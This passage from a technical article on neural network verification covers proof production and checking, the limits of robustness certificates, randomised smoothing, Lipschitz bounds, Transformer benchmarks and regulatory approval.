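Under these rules, (1.37506, 0) is invalid. The input (1.37496, 0) still earns points because its margin of 0.00008 is within the output tolerance, but it can't be used to overturn a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its result for a borderline input may differ from the exact one. Using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime makes the verdict reproducible, but another program might still give a different verdict.

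### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make its positive answers checkable by recording the proof as it searches. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this to Marabou. The record is a tree that contains every case split. At the end of each branch, it stores a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no common solution.

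For the running example, a counterexample would need h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.75 somewhere on the square. The tree has three cases:

| Case | Constraints to add up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ inactive | h₁ = 0, h₂ ≤ 2 | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 |
| both active | h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and twice x₁ ≤ 1 | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = 0, x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 |

Each result contradicts h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.75. The bound h₂ ≤ 2 in the first row follows from linear constraints together with the rule that if a ReLU's input is at most 2, so is its output. Marabou stores steps that use ReLU rules separately as lemmas, along with the rule used.

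A separate program, the checker, goes through the tree. It confirms that each split covers both phases of a ReLU, that each lemma follows from a permitted rule, and that the multipliers at the end of each branch give a contradiction. It doesn't have to search, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker for Marabou's proofs, along with a formal proof, written in the Imandra reasoning system, that the checker is correct.

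Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 properties that hold for the collision-avoidance networks. Recording the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. The proofs had over 1.46 million branch ends, of which 77 failed the check. A more precise solver, cvc5, confirmed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right even where rounding errors had made part of the recorded proof fail the check.

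The proofs did not cover the simplification Marabou applied to each problem before recording began. Isac and colleagues also had to switch off several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because the recorder did not support them, so the 5.7% excludes any slowdown from switching them off. The method was limited to ReLUs and other piecewise linear functions.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the record also grows with the number of splits, so proofs can become large. No method can guarantee short proofs for all networks unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. But many recorded lemmas are unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues trace which lemmas each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. Depending on the benchmark, this made proofs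 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

Even a fully checked proof applies to the network as computed in exact real arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out rounding errors in the deployed program. Few verifiers produce such proofs. No such feature appears in the 2025 competition report's descriptions of α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, CORA and NNV. In principle, α,β-CROWN could store its slopes and β multipliers for each case, and a checker could recompute the bounds from them with outward rounding. The checker would have to do this for every case in the search, and a hard problem could have millions of cases.

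## What does a robustness certificate leave uncovered?

Even a correct proof shows only that the network's decision stays the same across one perturbation set. How much protection this gives depends on whether the deployed system receives inputs like the verified ones, whether the decision was right, and which input changes the set includes.

### Inputs that nobody has verified

A certificate covers only one image and small changes to it, so certified accuracy on a test set is only a statistical estimate of the share of new images that the verifier would certify. If a verifier certifies 66% of 10,000 test images, the share for new images from the same source is within about one percentage point of that, with 95% confidence. The share could be much lower for images from another source. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that results on the usual test sets, such as MNIST,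 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, may not carry over to other data because these sets are not very diverse.

A system can run the verifier on each input as it arrives. This doesn't require the true label, since the verifier only checks that the predicted class stays the same. Interval bounds are fast enough for this, but they are useful only if they are tight. Branch and bound can take minutes per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

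For controllers with few inputs, a proof can cover a region of states, as with the collision-avoidance networks, or even the entire range, as in the cersyve benchmark. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 12 cersyve tasks, proving six and refuting six. A proof can't cover all photographs of a stop sign in this way, because no formula describes that set.

### A constant decision can be wrong

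At the input (3, 0), the running example has h₁ + h₂ = 6 and a margin of −3.25, so it predicts the rival class. The sum stays above 2.75 as long as each input moves by less than 1.625, so a verifier can certify the rival class on any ball around (3, 0) with a radius below 1.625. If an attacker reached this point by altering the original input (0, 0), the adversarial example would have a larger certified radius than the original's 1.375.

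Cullen and colleagues' central objection is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different decision, and exists for attacked inputs as well as clean ones. Even a classifier that gives every input the same class gets a certificate everywhere, though it is usually wrong. Adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certified radii because they often lie close to a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic without theoretical support.

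Certified accuracy avoids the problem by counting only test images that the network classifies correctly. A deployed system has no labels, but a certificate can still show that an attack did not change the decision, provided that the attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε and the input that arrives is certified for a ball of radius ε. The unaltered input then lies inside that ball, so the network would have made the same decision without the attack. (In the example, the attacker moved x₁ by 3, much further than 1.625.) Cullen and colleagues accept that decisions stay constant under such a limit, but point out that the decision may have been wrong to begin with. That is true, but the attack did not cause such a mistake, which is an ordinary classification error.

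They also argue that publishing certified radii can help attackers, who can search just outside the certified ball. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. But secrecy gives limited protection, because an attacker with a copy of the network can compute the certificates.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

A certificate for one kind of distance does not cover every change that is small under another. For an image with 784 pixels, an L2 ball of radius 1 contains an L∞ ball of radius only 1/28, or about 0.036, because changing every pixel by that amount already gives an L2 distance of 1. Conversely, an L∞ ball with ε = 0.1 excludes an image in which one pixel changes from black to white, although that change also has an L2 distance of 1.

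Changes to a few pixels need their own perturbation set, called an L0 ball, in which at most ε pixels may change but each can take any allowed value. There are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from a 28 × 28 image. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that handles L0 balls without listing every choice of pixels.

One method for certifying an image against changes to a few pixels starts from a linear lower bound on the margin, computed by bound propagation. It calculates how far each pixel could lower the bound, then subtracts the largest reductions, one for each pixel that may change. Suppose the bound is 1 at the original image, and the three most harmful pixels can lower it by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The bound is then 0.1 if two pixels may change and −0.2 if three may.

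If the bound is negative, FocusBranch splits the problem into cases by where the changed pixels are. Each case specifies a group of pixels and limits how many changes may fall outside it. This can exclude the worst combination and narrow the neurons' ranges. FocusBranch can add pixels to a group one at a time, or use overlapping groups that together cover every combination. It samples some cases beforehand to predict which strategy will be faster, and passes the cases it can't split further to a mixed-integer solver.

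| Pixels that may change | Images without a known attack | Proven robust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 56.8% |

The three-pixel row covers images tested on 13 small classifiers, and the other rows cover images tested on 11. With five pixels, the best earlier tool proved 375 images robust and FocusBranch proved 641. The largest network, with 34,688 neurons, took about 13 minutes per proof even with three pixels, so Deng and colleagues tested it on only ten images.

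Rotating or shifting an image can change many pixels by large amounts. If a sharp black-and-white edge moves by one pixel, the pixels along it change by the full range, although the picture looks almost the same. An L∞ ball around the original image that is large enough to include the shifted one would include every other image too.

The MetaRoom benchmark covers image changes caused by the movement of a robot's camera. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. The benchmark uses a three-dimensional scan to calculate how each pixel varies during the movement, then takes the pixel's smallest and largest values as the bounds of a box. The best tools in 2026 proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six. But the properties cover only shifts of up to about 10⁻⁵ metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and rotations of up to about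 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees.

A verifier could cover a larger movement with many small boxes. If every proof succeeded, 500 boxes would cover one centimetre. But a camera can move along three axes and rotate about each of them, and 500 steps for each of these six motions would require about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ boxes. The boxes also contain images that no camera position produces, such as one with a pixel at its brightest and its neighbour at its darkest, so a counterexample found in a box may never occur in practice.

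### Sets that depend on another model

When no formula describes a realistic change, a generative model can produce it. One competition benchmark joins such a model to a digit classifier. The generator takes an image and a few numbers that control how it is slanted (sheared), and the verifier checks all outputs for a small range of those numbers. Several tools settled all 72 tasks in 2026, proving 64 and refuting eight.

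These proofs cover every image the generator produces from that range. If real sheared digits have a blur that the generator never learned to reproduce, the proofs don't cover them. One can check how closely the generator can reproduce real examples, but the result is again statistical. The approach still has an advantage over L∞ balls, since a few meaningful numbers can describe changes that affect every pixel.

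Text is difficult to certify, first because a sentence can't be changed by a small numerical amount. The safeNLP benchmark therefore converts each sentence to a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together. The benchmark's developers made different versions of sentences by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase whole sentences. They then computed the smallest box containing the embeddings of all the versions. The verifier checks whether a small classifier gives every point in this box the same class.

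Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and two versions of a question were at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box around them also contains (0, 1), which may belong to a question with a different meaning or to no sentence at all. Another rephrasing might be at (1.2, 1), outside the box. In 30 dimensions, a box has about a billion corners, and the few sentences used to build it occupy very little of the space.

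The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 safeNLP properties and found counterexamples for the other 662. Such a counterexample is a point in the box, so it doesn't show that the classifier gets any actual sentence wrong. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, not the much larger language model that computes the embeddings. The developers suggest using verified classifiers of this kind as filters that screen inputs before they reach a more complex model. Certificates can also cover text directly. Cullen and colleagues mention work on edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced symbols.

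A certificate for a controller also depends on a model of the physical system. In the competition's quadrotor benchmark, a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion. The two best tools settled all 80 tasks and proved 68 of them, but their proofs apply only to an aircraft that moves exactly as this network predicts.

The usual remedy is to allow for model error in the proof. In the earlier one-variable control loop, the zonotope bound on the next state was ±0.75, so the proof that the state never leaves [−1, 1] still holds if the model is wrong by up to 0.25 at each step. Engineers have to show through measurements that the error stays within this limit, and a damaged rotor or a strong gust could push it higher.

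### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier built from the trained network rather than the network itself. This smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and chooses the most frequent class. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the class probabilities by much.

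Let σ be the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, p a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent class, and q an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's decision is then constant within an L2 distance of

r = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

Nobody can compute the exact class probabilities for a large network, so the method estimates bounds on p and q from samples. These bounds hold only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, and an unlucky sample can produce a radius that is too large. The certificate also guarantees nothing about the trained network on its own. That network could misclassify the original input and still produce the certificate above by classifying 90% of the noisy copies correctly. The guarantee applies to a deployed system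 only if it uses the smoothed classifier, which means running the network many times for each decision.

In return, smoothing works with almost any architecture and needs only enough memory to run the network. Its runs are independent, so they can be split across many processors. Bound propagation is more limited, but Cullen and colleagues go too far when they consider it infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, for changes affecting from one to all 150,528 input values. However, VGG-16 has a simple architecture, with only convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and fully connected layers, and 18 tasks are a small sample.

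Some verifiers also offer probabilistic results. NNV and its successor n2v can use conformal prediction, which uses sampled inputs to estimate a range that will contain the output with a stated probability. This scales better than their exact methods, but the output for a rare adversarial example may fall outside the range.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound K limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin at an input is m, the network's decision stays the same within a distance of m/K from that input. Computing this radius takes one run of the network and one division.

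In the running example, the margin changes by at most K = 2 per unit of L∞ distance. The margin at the origin is 2.75, so the certified radius is 2.75/2 = 1.375, which is the true threshold. Computing the smallest valid K is hard in large networks, and the simplest method multiplies together a bound for each layer. In the example, each of the two layers can double a change measured in L∞ distance, so this method gives K = 4 and a radius of 0.6875, the same as with intervals. In L2 distance, each layer can multiply a change by at most √2, so K = 2 and the radius is again exact. Training can keep these factors small, as it did for SortNet.

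A global Lipschitz bound K holds for all inputs, so a certificate based on it extends to inputs that nobody has seen. GloRo Nets use such a bound to provide a form of global robustness. They add an "abstain" output, and any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class unless the network abstains on at least one of them. As with a local certificate, the class may still be wrong.

According to Cullen and colleagues, Lipschitz methods can be ten times as fast as randomised smoothing, but they support fewer architectures and often certify smaller radii. They prove a guarantee about the network itself, while randomised smoothing's guarantee applies to a vote over the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input.

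### Transformers and language models

Verification of language networks began with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes POPQORN and Cert-RNN, which verify recurrent networks, and DeepT, which verifies Transformers.

The 2026 competition's main Transformer benchmark uses two small Vision Transformers, with two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, that classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The developers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. At ε = 1/255, with 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 images robust and vibecheck proved 111. The developers had already removed images that simple bounds could easily verify and images for which an attack succeeded, so these figures are not certified accuracies.

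ACT reported proofs for all 200 images. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because it contains almost no properties known to be false. Ten of ACT's answers elsewhere in the competition were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so the 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

A language model with seven billion parameters is about 90,000 times as large as these Transformers. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Certifying a 100-token answer would mean proving that none of the 100 choices changes. That requirement would be too strict, since many differently worded answers are equally good. The property that matters, such as a medical answer not being harmful, has no simple formula in terms of the network's scores.

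None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a model that generates text. However, they cite a 2026 preprint by Duong, Le and Nguyen on ZonoGPT, which works towards a method for verifying large GPT models.

### Do certificates make systems more secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They worry that a company with a "certified" model will neglect other protections, such as monitoring and human review. They also note that certified radii are often too small to rule out changes that people can't see. A certificate against altered inputs gives no protection against an attacker who steals the model or hides a harmful behaviour in it during training.

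They agree in principle that partial protection is better than none, but expect the harm from false confidence to outweigh the benefit. Their main support is an analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that companies can advertise without explaining its limits. The analogy makes the risk plausible, but doesn't show how often it occurs.

*Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates for ℓₚ balls, which include L∞ and L2 balls. It treats this robustness as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a network that fails on a small ball is also vulnerable to stronger attackers. The paper also argues that certificates end the cycle in which researchers propose a defence, others break it, and a new defence follows. Cullen and colleagues describe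 the same cycle and agree that ordinary defences can't end it.

The 2023 paper suggests there may be no fundamental trade-off between accuracy, robustness and certifiability. In practice, however, certifiable networks still lose accuracy at ε = 8/255.

The two positions are partly compatible, because a minimal requirement can be worth meeting even if it isn't enough. The case for certificates is stronger for sensor noise than for attackers who can choose any change they like. If a sensor has a known maximum error, an L∞ ball may describe its errors well, but an attacker can look for a change that the certificate doesn't cover, such as a rotation.

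### Mathematical proof and regulatory approval

In regulation, "certification" means that an authority approves a product for use. Collins Aerospace contributed a competition benchmark that shows how a proof can support such approval. Its three networks use a series of sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The competing tools check, among other properties, whether the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Seven tools settled all 62 tasks in 2026, proving 45 and refuting 17.

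Engineers could include the 45 proofs in an application for approval, but they would still need evidence that the training data represent real flights, that the sensors work and that maintenance crews use the estimates correctly. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published a report on formal methods for "learning assurance", EASA's term for evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process. Mathematical proofs are one source of such evidence.

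Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must address attacks that include adversarial examples and tampering with training data. The article does not specify a perturbation set or radius, or require a mathematical proof. A developer could use a certificate as part of the evidence, but a certified network could still fall short, for example if its training data had been tampered with. Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, but a certificate applies only to one set of weights, so retraining the network invalidates it.
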